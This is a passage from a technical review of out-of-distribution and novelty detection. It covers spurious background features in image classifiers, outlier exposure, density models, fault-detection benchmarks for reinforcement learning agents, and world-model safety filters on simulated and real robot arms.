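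Suppose a network learns to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs in which 90% of the birds appear against the matching background, water or land. The background is a spurious feature. The network adds 3 points for a waterbird's shape and 2 for a water background, and subtracts 3 for a landbird's shape and 2 for a land background. It converts the total *s* into a probability that the bird is a waterbird, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>).

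| Photograph | Score | Confidence in "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 3 + 2 = 5 | 99% |
| Waterbird on land | 3 − 2 = 1 | 73% |
| Boat on water | 0 + 2 = 2 | 88% |

The network labels every bird correctly, so its accuracy doesn't reveal a problem. A detector that flags low confidence but must accept 95% of familiar photographs can't set its threshold above 73%, because one familiar photograph in ten has a mismatched background and a confidence of 73%. The detector accepts the boat as a waterbird because it uses only the network's confidence, which came from the water.

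Something similar could happen to the driving agent. If driving on was always correct in the simulator when the lane was open, an open lane would make the agent confident about driving on even with an ambulance behind it.

Networks tend to learn easy features first, and may then fail to learn others. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) traced this process in networks trained to detect prostate tumours. The researchers imaged the same tissue with the usual coloured stain and in ten bands of infrared light. The infrared images contained enough information to reconstruct the stained ones, and networks trained on the reconstructions were right 83.2% of the time, compared with only 76.4% for networks trained directly on the infrared images.

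The infrared networks had learned almost nothing about shape. When Oh and colleagues replaced each infrared image with its average spectrum and retrained, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. Doing the same with the stained images lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. They explain that the spectrum alone fits about 83% of the infrared training images, which leaves little training error from which the network could learn tissue structure. The network fits the remaining images using small variations in the spectrum that don't carry over to new patients.

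Oh and colleagues also tested 11 measures of epistemic uncertainty by discarding the most uncertain images and checking whether confidence matched accuracy on the rest. The infrared networks did worse on all 11, probably because difficult tissue differs from ordinary tissue in structure, which these networks barely encode. Standard methods for discouraging shortcuts raised accuracy by at most 4 points.

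The study covered only 14 patients, and the labels came from the stained images, which may have favoured the networks trained on those images. The spectrum is also partly a genuine sign of cancer, unlike the background of a bird photograph, which is a spurious clue to the kind of bird.

### Bird photographs with controlled backgrounds

Ming, Yin and Li (2021) ran the founding experiment on spurious features and novelty detection in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained networks on Waterbirds, a collection of bird images in which the experimenter controls how often the background matches the bird. They then tested a detector on land and water scenes without birds, which contain only the spurious feature, and, for comparison, on ordinary novel images, which contain neither the birds nor the backgrounds.

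The table gives FPR95, here the share of novel images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. This is the usual convention for image benchmarks and applies to the later figures in this section. The detector was the energy score, which combines the network's scores for all the classes.

| Birds on the matching background | Land and water scenes | iSUN (other scenes) | LSUN (other scenes) | House numbers |
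|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 15.3% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 43.2% | 43.3% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 57.4% | 52.7% | 43.9% |

The networks classified 93.9% of the novel water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the novel land scenes as landbirds, which is strong evidence that they relied on the background.

The correlation explains only part of the failure. At 50% the background does not help predict the bird, yet the detector still accepted 59.9% of the birdless scenes. Results for these scenes varied by 12 to 13 points between training runs, about as much as the rise from 59.9% to 74.4%. Acceptance rose more for the ordinary novel images. This may be because a stronger correlation makes the network less confident about birds on the wrong background, so the threshold has to drop for every image.

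Two other datasets support the main result. With coloured digits, FPR95 on spurious novelty rose from 5.4% to 30.5% as the link between digit and background colour grew stronger. In a collection of celebrity portraits, most grey-haired people were men. A network trained to recognise grey hair labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired, and its detector accepted 71% of them, compared with 6% to 19% of ordinary novel images.

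Ming and colleagues also tried a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from each class, allowing for how much those features normally vary. With 70% of birds on the matching background, it accepted 0.8% of ordinary novel images but 69.4% of the birdless land and water scenes. A detector based on the top class's probability accepted 47.5% and 74.7%, respectively. Measuring distance therefore helped greatly with ordinary novel images but very little with the scenes, and the detector would have looked almost perfect on a benchmark of only ordinary novel images.

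### Novel inputs with arbitrarily high confidence

Ming and colleagues also proved that a classifier can be as confident as you like about an input with no evidence for any class. In their model, the class features and the spurious features both follow Gaussian distributions, and the classifier is linear. Let *s* now be the strength of a spurious signal in the input, and let *a* be its average strength in one class divided by its variance. If the two classes are equally common and the input's other features favour neither, the confidence *c* is

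$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2as}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{1}{2a}\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

An input can look ordinary and still get a confidence high enough to cause trouble. Any confidence below 100% corresponds to some signal strength *s*. Suppose the signal is the amount of water in the picture, with an average of 1 and a variance of 1 among waterbird photographs, so *a* = 1. A birdless scene with the average amount of water for those photographs gets a confidence of 88%. A confidence of 99% requires a strength of 2.3, which about one in ten waterbird photographs exceeds. A confidence of 99.99% requires a strength of 4.6, which only about one in 6,000 exceeds, so a detector could flag that amount of water as unusual.

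Training in several environments, such as different lakes and forests, and keeping only rules that work equally well in all of them may not eliminate reliance on spurious features. Ming and colleagues prove that some combination of spurious features also works equally well in all the environments whenever there are no more environments than spurious features and the features' averages in the different environments are linearly independent. A designer can add simulated environments, but a realistic scene has a great many incidental features. Five training methods of this general type made little difference in experiments. The best reduced FPR95 on the birdless scenes from 74.2% to 70.8%, well within the variation between runs.

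The theorem concerns confidence, so it does not rule out a detector that identifies when no bird is present. In the portrait experiment, the features of bald men lay between the clusters for the two hair colours, but some overlapped with those of the familiar portraits.

### Measuring what the features leave out

A detector can also fail without any spurious background, as in the earlier test where a distance detector scored an AUROC of only 0.537 on dogs. The network had been trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and classified them with about 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. In another test, Li and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it did real trucks.

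To measure how much information is missing, Li and colleagues freeze a network and train a linear probe on its features. The probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to separate familiar images from novel ones. Real detectors don't have those labels, so the probe's performance is an approximate upper limit on theirs. Li and colleagues call 1 minus the probe's AUROC the irreducible error, but it is irreducible only for linear classifiers, since a more complex probe might find information that a linear one misses.

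Even when the features contain the information needed to detect novel images, a detector may fail to use it. When Li and colleagues used knowledge of the novel images to pick the most useful directions in the feature space, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that best revealed one collection of novel images made others harder to detect. Familiar data alone aren't enough to choose the directions, just as they weren't enough to determine the minimum distance in the learnability theorems.

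In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) repeated the probe test on networks that predict the properties of materials. They held out groups such as nitrides or cubic crystals and tried 15 detectors in 264 settings. The best detector averaged an AUROC of 0.531, and the linear probe only 0.543. In most settings the probe failed along with the detectors, which suggests that the features would have to change. A better detector might have helped in the minority of settings where only the probe did well.

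Missing these materials was often harmless, because in 111 of the 264 settings the networks predicted the novel materials at least as accurately as the familiar ones. Where the networks did worse on novel materials, distance and density detectors tended to do better as the gap in accuracy widened. Even so, using the detectors to decide which predictions to withhold gave at most 37% of the benefit of withholding the worst predictions first.

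Some apparent failures come from faulty benchmarks. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The test counted memos as novel, although the network had trained on memos and the detector had learned to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

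The gap that Li and colleagues describe remained after this correction. In 19 settings without the fault, a linear reader with labelled novel examples scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. The gap varied widely. For memos, the best detector scored 0.937 and the reader 0.985. For newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the reader 0.88.

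### Epistemic uncertainty as familiar data accumulate

Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for detecting novelty. As familiar data accumulate, the Bayesian posterior concentrates on fewer and fewer models. With unlimited data, one model would remain and epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but an aeroplane would still be just as novel to a cat-and-dog classifier. They tested this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that had a Bayesian last layer. As the training set grew, the classifier got worse at detecting novelty, and its performance approached that of an ordinary single model.

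A small example shows when this argument holds. Suppose a model predicts *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, where both weights start with a variance of 1 and the noise also has a variance of 1. Every training input is (1, 0), so the data contain information about *w*<sub>1</sub> but not *w*<sub>2</sub>. After *n* examples, the variance of *w*<sub>1</sub> is 1/(*n* + 1).

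| Input | Epistemic variance after 9 examples | After 999 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar: (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Stronger familiar feature: (3, 0) | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| New feature: (1, 1) | 1.1 | 1.001 |

The epistemic uncertainty at (3, 0) almost disappears but stays nine times the level at familiar inputs, so a detector that ranks inputs by epistemic uncertainty alone could still flag that point. A detector based on overall confidence would have more trouble, because overall confidence also reflects irreducible uncertainty about the label, which eventually becomes much larger than the shrinking epistemic part. Li and colleagues' comparison with a single model concerns overall confidence, because a single model has no epistemic uncertainty to measure.

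The uncertainty at (1, 1) never vanishes, much as with the missing bit in Young's construction. This helps a detector only if the representation contains the second feature. If a network encodes dogs as cats, its Bayesian last layer would receive (1, 0) for a dog. The missing feature is therefore a more basic problem than posterior contraction.

Wider networks show a similar difference between the size of the uncertainty and how well it ranks inputs. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) measured disagreement in ensembles trained on handwritten digits. As the members became wider, they disagreed less about both familiar and novel images, and the average difference between the two shrank, but the AUROC improved slightly. The paper cites earlier work in which detection became significantly worse for similar ensembles trained on small colour photographs.

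Researchers still commonly judge epistemic uncertainty by how well it detects novelty. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, describes this as a second standard test. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), mutual information, which measures the part of uncertainty due to disagreement between models, separated familiar from novel images most reliably. The paper warns that this result may depend on the kind of novelty and how it is tested.

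### Outlier exposure

One remedy is to show the network some novel examples during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors with a large auxiliary collection of outliers and found that they became significantly better at detecting other kinds of novelty. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, a network with *K* classes minimises

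$$L = E_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\ln p(y\mid x)\big] + \alpha\,E_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p(k\mid x')\Big]$$

The first term rewards the right label *y* on a familiar image *x*. The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability on an outlier *x′*, for example 10% each for ten classes. The constant α sets the weight of the second term.

Li and colleagues trained a network on ten classes of small photographs, using other photographs as outliers. Detection improved for most collections of new classes but not for handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. When familiar classes appeared in a new style or with added noise, accuracy fell by more than 10%. The network had learned to be unsure about unusual images, including many that it could otherwise have labelled correctly. A car that detected more ambulances but became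 less accurate in rain might not be safer overall.

A large supply of outliers doesn't guarantee good detection. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treated 100 ImageNet classes as familiar and 800 others as outliers. Ordinary outlier exposure still accepted 69.2% of the novel test images as familiar. The paper's method reduced this to 63.6% but also lowered AUROC from 0.858 to 0.808.

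The most encouraging result for driving comes from *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026), which inserts computer-generated objects into street scenes. The full list had 90 object types, 20 of which also occurred in the test scenes, but the detector still generalised to types missing from its training. Performance dropped with a shorter list, and the paper attributes this to lower variety. A quarter of the inserted objects gave most of the improvement, with no measurable loss of accuracy on familiar objects.

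Developers could do the same cheaply in a simulator. But the method relies on outside knowledge, both in the list of objects and in what the image generator learned from real photographs. It also flags only objects that look strange, and an ambulance may not look strange.

### An added "unseen" class

A developer can add a "none of these" class to the network instead of making it unsure about outliers. A cat-and-dog classifier then doesn't have to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease images, treats the extra class as a kind of upper bound on what a detector can achieve, because the developer must know and label the novel data in advance.

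Li and colleagues tested what happens when novel data differ from what the developer expected. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class for novel inputs. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups. It did poorly on hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines. The network had learned to associate the extra class with the appearance of cups and skyscrapers. It could not learn what novel inputs look like in general, because they have no common appearance.

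In the simulator, a classifier with an extra class trained on fallen trees and stray animals might therefore detect other obstacles but still classify an ambulance as an ordinary vehicle.

### Larger models and broader pretraining

Pretraining on varied data can give a network features that it wouldn't have learned from its final task. Li and colleagues compared networks on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes missing from the standard ImageNet training set. A detector based on the top class's probability accepted 83% of the novel images with a small network, ResNet-18, and 56% with a very large one, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, pretrained on internet-scale data. A linear probe on the large model still had an error above 5%, and the best real detector did considerably worse than the probe.

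The content of the pretraining data seems to matter as well as the amount. Among 54 models, novelty detection generally improved with accuracy on familiar classes. But some of the best models had trained on a larger version of ImageNet that included the supposedly novel classes. They scored much higher on detection than similar models, although their accuracy on familiar classes was nearly the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture but different training methods, and concluded that accuracy is an unreliable guide to novelty detection.

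Pretrained features can also prevent many of the errors that a spurious background causes. In *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) used a pretrained network's unchanged features in a simple detector that measured the distance to the nearest training images. It accepted only 4.8% of the birdless scenes in the Waterbirds test. Training the network further on the bird images generally made detection worse, particularly for detectors that use its features. This suggests that the original failure came partly from training on the task, which discarded information the network had started with.

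The same approach failed on the celebrity portraits. All 12 detectors that Zohrabi and colleagues tested on those portraits, including their own, accepted more than 93% of the bald men. Their method divides each class into groups according to which other class its images resemble, so that a bird on the wrong background gets its own reference point. On pictures of cars with misleading backgrounds and objects, its FPR95 was 19.0%, compared with 42.5% for the nearest-image detector. Averaged over five datasets, however, it accepted 49.1% of novel images.

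For a driving agent, a frozen network pretrained on real photographs is probably the most practical of these remedies, although the detector would no longer depend on simulation alone. Someone would still have to check that the network's features distinguish an ambulance from a van.

### Density and generative models

A detector could estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution without using class labels. Generative models do this for images, but Hendrycks and colleagues observed that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles may assign higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they were trained on.

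Better models don't necessarily solve this problem, because an input that is improbable under the training data isn't necessarily likely to be novel. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar readings drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and novel readings from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar readings flags those far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model wrongly centred far below 0 flags only the highest readings and reaches 0.92.

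The absurd model scores higher only because the novel readings happen to lie above the familiar ones. If the novel readings were centred on −2, its AUROC would fall to 0.08, while the perfect model would still score 0.86. The example shows that an accurate density model isn't the best detector for a particular kind of novelty, but it is also a reason to prefer one when nobody knows which kind to expect.

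With images, even an accurate model may rely on the wrong details. Li and colleagues trained generative models of several sizes on portraits and found that those that fit the portraits better weren't consistently better at detecting other photographs. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which learns to restore noisy images, did reasonably well at detecting unfamiliar plants and animals but failed badly on close-up textures, which it could often restore accurately despite never having trained on them. In the materials tests by Yu and colleagues, a density model that worked on the network's features instead of the raw input had an average AUROC of only 0.520.

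The probability a model assigns to an input also depends on how finely the model divides inputs into categories. Li and colleagues imagine training data that is half dogs and half cats, with the dogs split evenly among 1,000 breeds and the cats among 10. Each dog breed is then a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that tracks breeds would rate every dog as more anomalous than any cat. A density model of traffic might likewise rate an unusual but harmless lorry as more anomalous than an ambulance that resembles a common van.

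## Tests on reinforcement learning agents, simulators and learned world models

Unlike a classifier, an agent helps determine its next input through its actions. Suppose a car trained in simulation enters a bend on tyres that grip less than the simulated ones. Its sensor readings are all ordinary at first, but the car slides wide and a second later is in a position that never occurred in training. An input-only detector may then raise an alarm, though perhaps too late to prevent a crash.

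If the car brakes on a straight road and takes longer to stop, it may still pass only through combinations of speed and position that occurred in training. In that case, only the change from one moment to the next is new.

### Nine faults in a moon-landing game

Mittag and colleagues designed OOD-RL-Bench to cover both situations. At each step, their agent received eight numbers, including the lander's position, speed and tilt, and fired one of three engines or none. Each run lasted up to 500 steps and each fault began at step 166, which left at most 334 steps to detect it. They tested eight detectors on nine faults, with 20 runs per fault.

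The first five faults in the table change only the recording of a normal flight, so the agent never acted on the false readings. The other four change the flight itself. For each fault, the table shows the detector with the highest AUROC. FPR95 is the share of clean steps flagged when the threshold catches 95% of faulty steps. The delay uses the detector's own threshold and counts a run without an alarm as 334 steps.

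| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sensor readings drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Readings jump to a new range | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 84.6% | 322.8 |
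| Engine command sticks | Density | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45.3 |
| All movements exaggerated | PEDM | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297.3 |
| Exaggeration grows gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326.1 |
| Movements exaggerated only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334.0 |

PEDM, which compares the actual next state with an ensemble's predictions, had the highest average AUROC over the nine faults, at 0.874. Time-series features, which summarise averages, trends and other patterns over a short window, came next at 0.839. Density scored 0.730 and ensemble disagreement 0.720.

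The density detector caught the stuck engine because the agent's actions affect its later inputs. The detector flags only unusual states and has no direct information about an engine fault, but the wrong thrust soon pushed the lander into states that are rare in normal flight.

The low AUROC for the last fault may partly reflect how Mittag and colleagues labelled the data. They count every step after the fault begins as faulty, although the lander moves normally whenever the main engine is off. If that engine fired on 27% of steps, a detector that recognised every altered step and treated the rest as normal would have an AUROC of 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.64. PEDM's score also did not cross its alarm threshold within the 334 steps, which is stronger evidence that it failed. Another detector raised an alarm after 146 steps on average, but its AUROC was 0.470, so its alarms probably had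 little to do with the fault.

Mittag and colleagues also varied how much the lander's movements were exaggerated and measured PEDM's performance at each level.

| Movements multiplied by | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.608 | 69.5% |
| 1.3 | 0.714 | 56.4% |
| 1.6 | 0.826 | 39.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.882 | 28.7% |
| 2.2 | 0.927 | 17.0% |

The high score in the main results therefore came from a simulator in which everything moved more than twice as far as it should. A 15% difference, which seems a more plausible error for a carefully built simulator, was hard to distinguish from normal flight. But such a small difference might not matter to the agent, and the labels don't show whether the agent's actions were wrong because they only record when a fault was present.

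### Comparing predictions with outcomes

PEDM and ensemble disagreement both use an ensemble, but only PEDM uses the state that follows the action. Suppose three networks predict that a car's speed after a second of braking will be 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 metres per second. The car actually slows to 10.1 on a dry road but only to 11.5 on a wet one. The networks receive the same speed and brake position in both cases, so the variance of their predictions is about 0.007 on either road. The squared error of their average prediction rises from 0 on the dry road to 1.96 on the wet one.

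The networks share almost all of this error, so it barely affects how much they disagree. The agent can check their predictions against the actual outcome, which it observes at every step.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compared ensemble disagreement with prediction error. They trained a world model on images from 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. Ensemble disagreement was about the same inside and outside the zone, and stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and a controller that used this error steered away in time.

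Cao and Bansal also tested a signal that checks whether the system's estimates of future safety are consistent from one step to the next. The signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. The system had learned these estimates inside the faulty world model, so they could be consistent and still be wrong about the road.

Danesh and Fern built tests for changed dynamics in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021). Their detectors predicted future observations and raised an alarm when the predictions failed. They noted that how far ahead a detector predicts affects which changes it can find and how long it takes to find them.

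Prediction error is available only after the agent has acted. At 15 decisions per second, a typical rate for a robot arm, one step takes 67 milliseconds, during which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 1.3 metres. A one-step delay is acceptable if the danger builds up over many steps, but not if a single action can break something. Thresholds add further delay. PEDM's threshold was so strict that its alarm came 272 steps after the fault on average, compared with 49 for time-series features. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

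### How planners find errors in a world model

An agent can test its plans in a world model before acting, rather than learn about danger by acting. A planner predicts the result of many action sequences and chooses the one with the best prediction. The chosen plan is often one that the model overrates, as in the earlier calculation for the best of *K* candidates. *CriticJEPA* (2026) notes that this search can favour unfamiliar inputs for which the model's predictions are wrongly optimistic.

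*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) treats failed plans as adversarial examples for the world model. It cites an earlier case in which the true return fell over successive rounds of planning while the predicted return stayed high. Such an error does harm only if it changes how the model ranks plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a value inversion, in which the model ranks plans in the wrong order.

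*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes this kind of error with a simulated arm that moves a cube. In some failed runs, the gripper missed the cube, but the world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. A better search could not help, because the model rated the missed grasp as a success. Retraining the model on the planner's failures, and then retraining the planner, raised success on harder tasks from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. This correction needed outcomes from the environment that the model was imitating, so correcting a model of the real world this way would require letting the robot fail there.

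More powerful search does not necessarily make exploitation of a learned model worse. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns for several planners. Predicted returns were too high by similar amounts for all of them, from 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and from 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. A planner that combined gradients with random sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone. Some overestimation was expected because the method for estimating long-term value was designed to favour better outcomes.

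A common defence is to score each plan by the ensemble's average predicted return minus λ times the ensemble's disagreement, where λ is the penalty weight. The following example uses three plans with λ = 1.

| Plan | True return | Average prediction | Disagreement | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| B | 2 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 13 | 0.5 | 12.5 |

The planner chooses B without the penalty and C, which is even worse, with it. No value of λ would make it choose A, because A and C have the same disagreement. The penalty removes errors that the members disagree about, but the planner can still find errors that they share. MOReL, a stricter method, treats highly uncertain transitions as dead ends, but it too can only block errors that its uncertainty estimate detects.

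*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a disagreement penalty on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. Training produced no useful behaviour without the penalty, but even with it the arm failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% when the blocks' size, weight and friction varied. Adding a strict limit on disagreement, as part of a separate safety system, reduced these failure rates to 26% and 36%, though 33% and 23% of runs, respectively, then ended with the task unfinished.

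Disagreement can also fall during a long imagined sequence without the predictions improving. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (*Biased Dreams*, 2026) studied world models that compress camera images into a short code, called a latent state, and predict the next code. They used four simulated control tasks and an ensemble of five predictors. When imagined sequences started from unfamiliar states, the predicted codes tended to drift back towards familiar ones. Disagreement then fell, although the imagined body positions remained far from the true ones.

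The model overestimated returns when those familiar codes corresponded to highly rewarded behaviour. By contrast, disagreement stayed high in an ensemble that predicted physical positions and speeds directly, as its predictions became unstable. Berger and colleagues based their account of the drift on plots of selected sequences, which they caution are observations, not definitive findings. Even so, their results are a reason not to treat low disagreement late in an imagined plan as a sign that the plan is safe.

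### Safety filters on real robots

A safety filter checks each action that a robot's controller proposes and substitutes a safer one if it predicts danger. Seo and colleagues built a filter called UNISafe on a world model trained on recorded successes and failures. A separate ensemble predicts the next latent state, and UNISafe treats a transition as a failure if the ensemble's predictions differ too much, even if the world model predicts a good outcome. Seo and colleagues trained a backup controller inside the world model to avoid both known failures and uncertain transitions, so UNISafe can intervene before the robot reaches either.

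The first test of UNISafe used a simulated car whose true danger zones could be calculated. Although none of the 1,000 training runs entered the failure region, UNISafe correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. A version that measured only the familiarity of the predicted state identified just 56% of unsafe states, because the world model often predicted a familiar state after an unfamiliar action. In one imagined run, the car entered a danger zone and then jumped to a safe place. UNISafe's ensemble did better because it evaluated the action together with the state.

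Seo and colleagues then used a real robot arm to pull blocks from a Jenga tower. They trained on 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure, and used another 30 held-out recordings to set the disagreement threshold. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had originally made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with a similar filter that ignored uncertainty. UNISafe replaced 19% of the actions, and the other filter 8%.

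All 50 sequences were failures, so this test doesn't show how often UNISafe interrupts safe behaviour. The simulated block-pulling task gives a better idea of how much it interferes. Over 1,000 starting positions, UNISafe reduced failures from 41% to 20%, but it replaced 38% of actions and left 8% of runs unfinished. The filter without uncertainty had a failure rate of 30% and replaced 7% of actions.

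Cao and Bansal developed a filter that uses prediction error instead of ensemble disagreement. At each step, it measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new observation. It then evaluates the proposed action by the worst state within a certain radius of the next prediction. The radius is a percentile of past errors. Whenever an error exceeds the radius, the filter raises the percentile by 4 points, and otherwise lowers it by 1 point. These changes balance when one error in five exceeds the radius.

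The adjustment keeps the long-run share of errors that exceed the radius near 20%, even if conditions change. In practice, Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, and with the cap their guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. The guarantee limits how often errors exceed the radius, but not how often the robot fails. They describe the method as reactive because the filter becomes more cautious only after a prediction goes wrong.

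Cao and Bansal compared four filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. For each filter and condition, they replayed 20 recorded successes and 20 recorded failures. When the arm suddenly jerked, UNISafe and the error-based filter still rescued many of the failed throws. The jerk was an unusual action, so the predictions of UNISafe's ensemble disagreed.

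When the camera images were ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) old, the best of the other filters rescued half as many throws as the error-based filter. Each old image looked ordinary, and the ensemble's predictions mostly agreed despite the prediction errors. With 20 replays per condition, small differences between filters could be due to chance, but this pattern matches the results for the slippery zone and the lander's delayed readings.

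UNISafe can also be too cautious. In Cao and Bansal's tests on a simulated arm, it had the fewest failures when they altered the timing of the model or the observations. But it often stalled because it kept treating new states as unsafe.

The Jenga and tomato experiments tested whether an ensemble can reveal a world model's errors when both are trained on the same recordings of real robots. It did so when the actions were unusual, but much less reliably when only the timing was wrong. Because the world models were trained on real recordings, these experiments don't directly test the gap between simulation and reality.

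### Failure detectors trained without failures

Failures are hard to collect and to list in advance, so some developers train detectors only on successful runs. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained a world model this way and tried both its own uncertainty estimate and its prediction error as scores. One test used a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block into a slot, with 512 normal runs and 2,048 runs in which they either changed the block's colour or reduced its friction. The uncertainty estimate was generally higher in all the altered conditions.

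This score doesn't use the next outcome, but it can still respond to a change in friction because the model's input includes a window of recent states and actions. If the block has just slid further than usual, that movement is part of the input. A detector that uses recent history can therefore pick up some changes in the consequences of actions that a single reading wouldn't reveal, provided that at least one altered outcome has already occurred.

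Ward and colleagues also used recordings of real two-armed robots handling cables in a data centre. Across their benchmarks, they report that their method's failure detection rate was 3.8% higher than the next-best learned method's, with about a twentieth as many trainable parameters. They used normal runs to set a threshold that limits false alarms, but warn that this limit may not hold as hardware wears out or sensors drift.

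Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, studied robots that learn by imitating people. Their system, FAIL-Detect, computes a score from observations and planned actions and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that varies during the task. The most reliable score came from a network that transforms familiar observations into ordinary random noise. An observation that turns into unusually large noise gets a high score.

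The tests measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. The best score for each condition, which a developer could not have known in advance, averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on two real tasks, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The simulated tests used up to 2,000 runs per condition and the real ones only 20 to 50.

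Even 74% would produce many false alarms if failures were rare. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail and the detector correctly classifies 74% of the failures and 74% of the successes. It would raise about 7 correct alarms and 23 false ones.

False alarms became much more common when the real scene changed. Xu and colleagues started one task with a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar blue spatula, and the other with a green towel instead of a white or grey one. With alarm thresholds set on familiar scenes, most detectors flagged most runs, sometimes including nearly all the successful ones. Yet the robot folded the towel in 58% of 50 runs, so the detectors were responding to novelty even when the robot could cope with it.

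Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successes were slow or jerky enough to count as failures. Setting a separate threshold for each scene helped, but this required successful runs in every new scene. In simulation, moving the camera by 10 centimetres caused much less trouble, and thresholds from the original scene still worked well. A developer who had tested only in simulation would have underestimated the number of false alarms on the real robots.

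### Faults chosen by the designers

Designers can inject only faults that they think of and that the simulator can represent. Mittag and colleagues could exaggerate a lander's movements because the simulator already included them. A driving simulator without emergency vehicles cannot be set to produce an ambulance.

The average score also depends on which faults are tested. With the best detector for each fault in OOD-RL-Bench, the AUROC averages 0.998 over the first four faults in the table and 0.810 over the other five. Adding more kinds of sensor noise would raise the overall average without improving any detector.

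In an earlier benchmark, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues tested detectors on disturbances that were correlated over time, and the leading ones failed. They observed that previous tests had used independent random noise or fixed changes, such as different gravity. They then designed a detector, DEXTER, to find the correlated disturbances. Its success is evidence about that type of fault, but the tests may omit other types. Aljaafari and colleagues still list realistic benchmarks as one of the field's two main challenges.

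Missing an injected fault is stronger evidence about a detector than catching one. A detector that catches noisy sensors may still miss many other problems, but one that misses delayed readings in a simple game cannot be relied on to catch every timing fault. Automated searches can find failures that nobody listed, but only in situations the simulator can produce.

The collapsed towers and many of the failures in Xu and colleagues' tests are better evidence in one respect, because they arose while robots were attempting the task. In one simulated task, a square part slipped from the gripper early in some runs and late in others, or landed at an angle. But these failures came from the same tasks, and usually the same equipment, as the training data, so they provide little information about how the detectors would perform in a situation nobody had thought to include.

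## Finding confident errors with labels from outside the model

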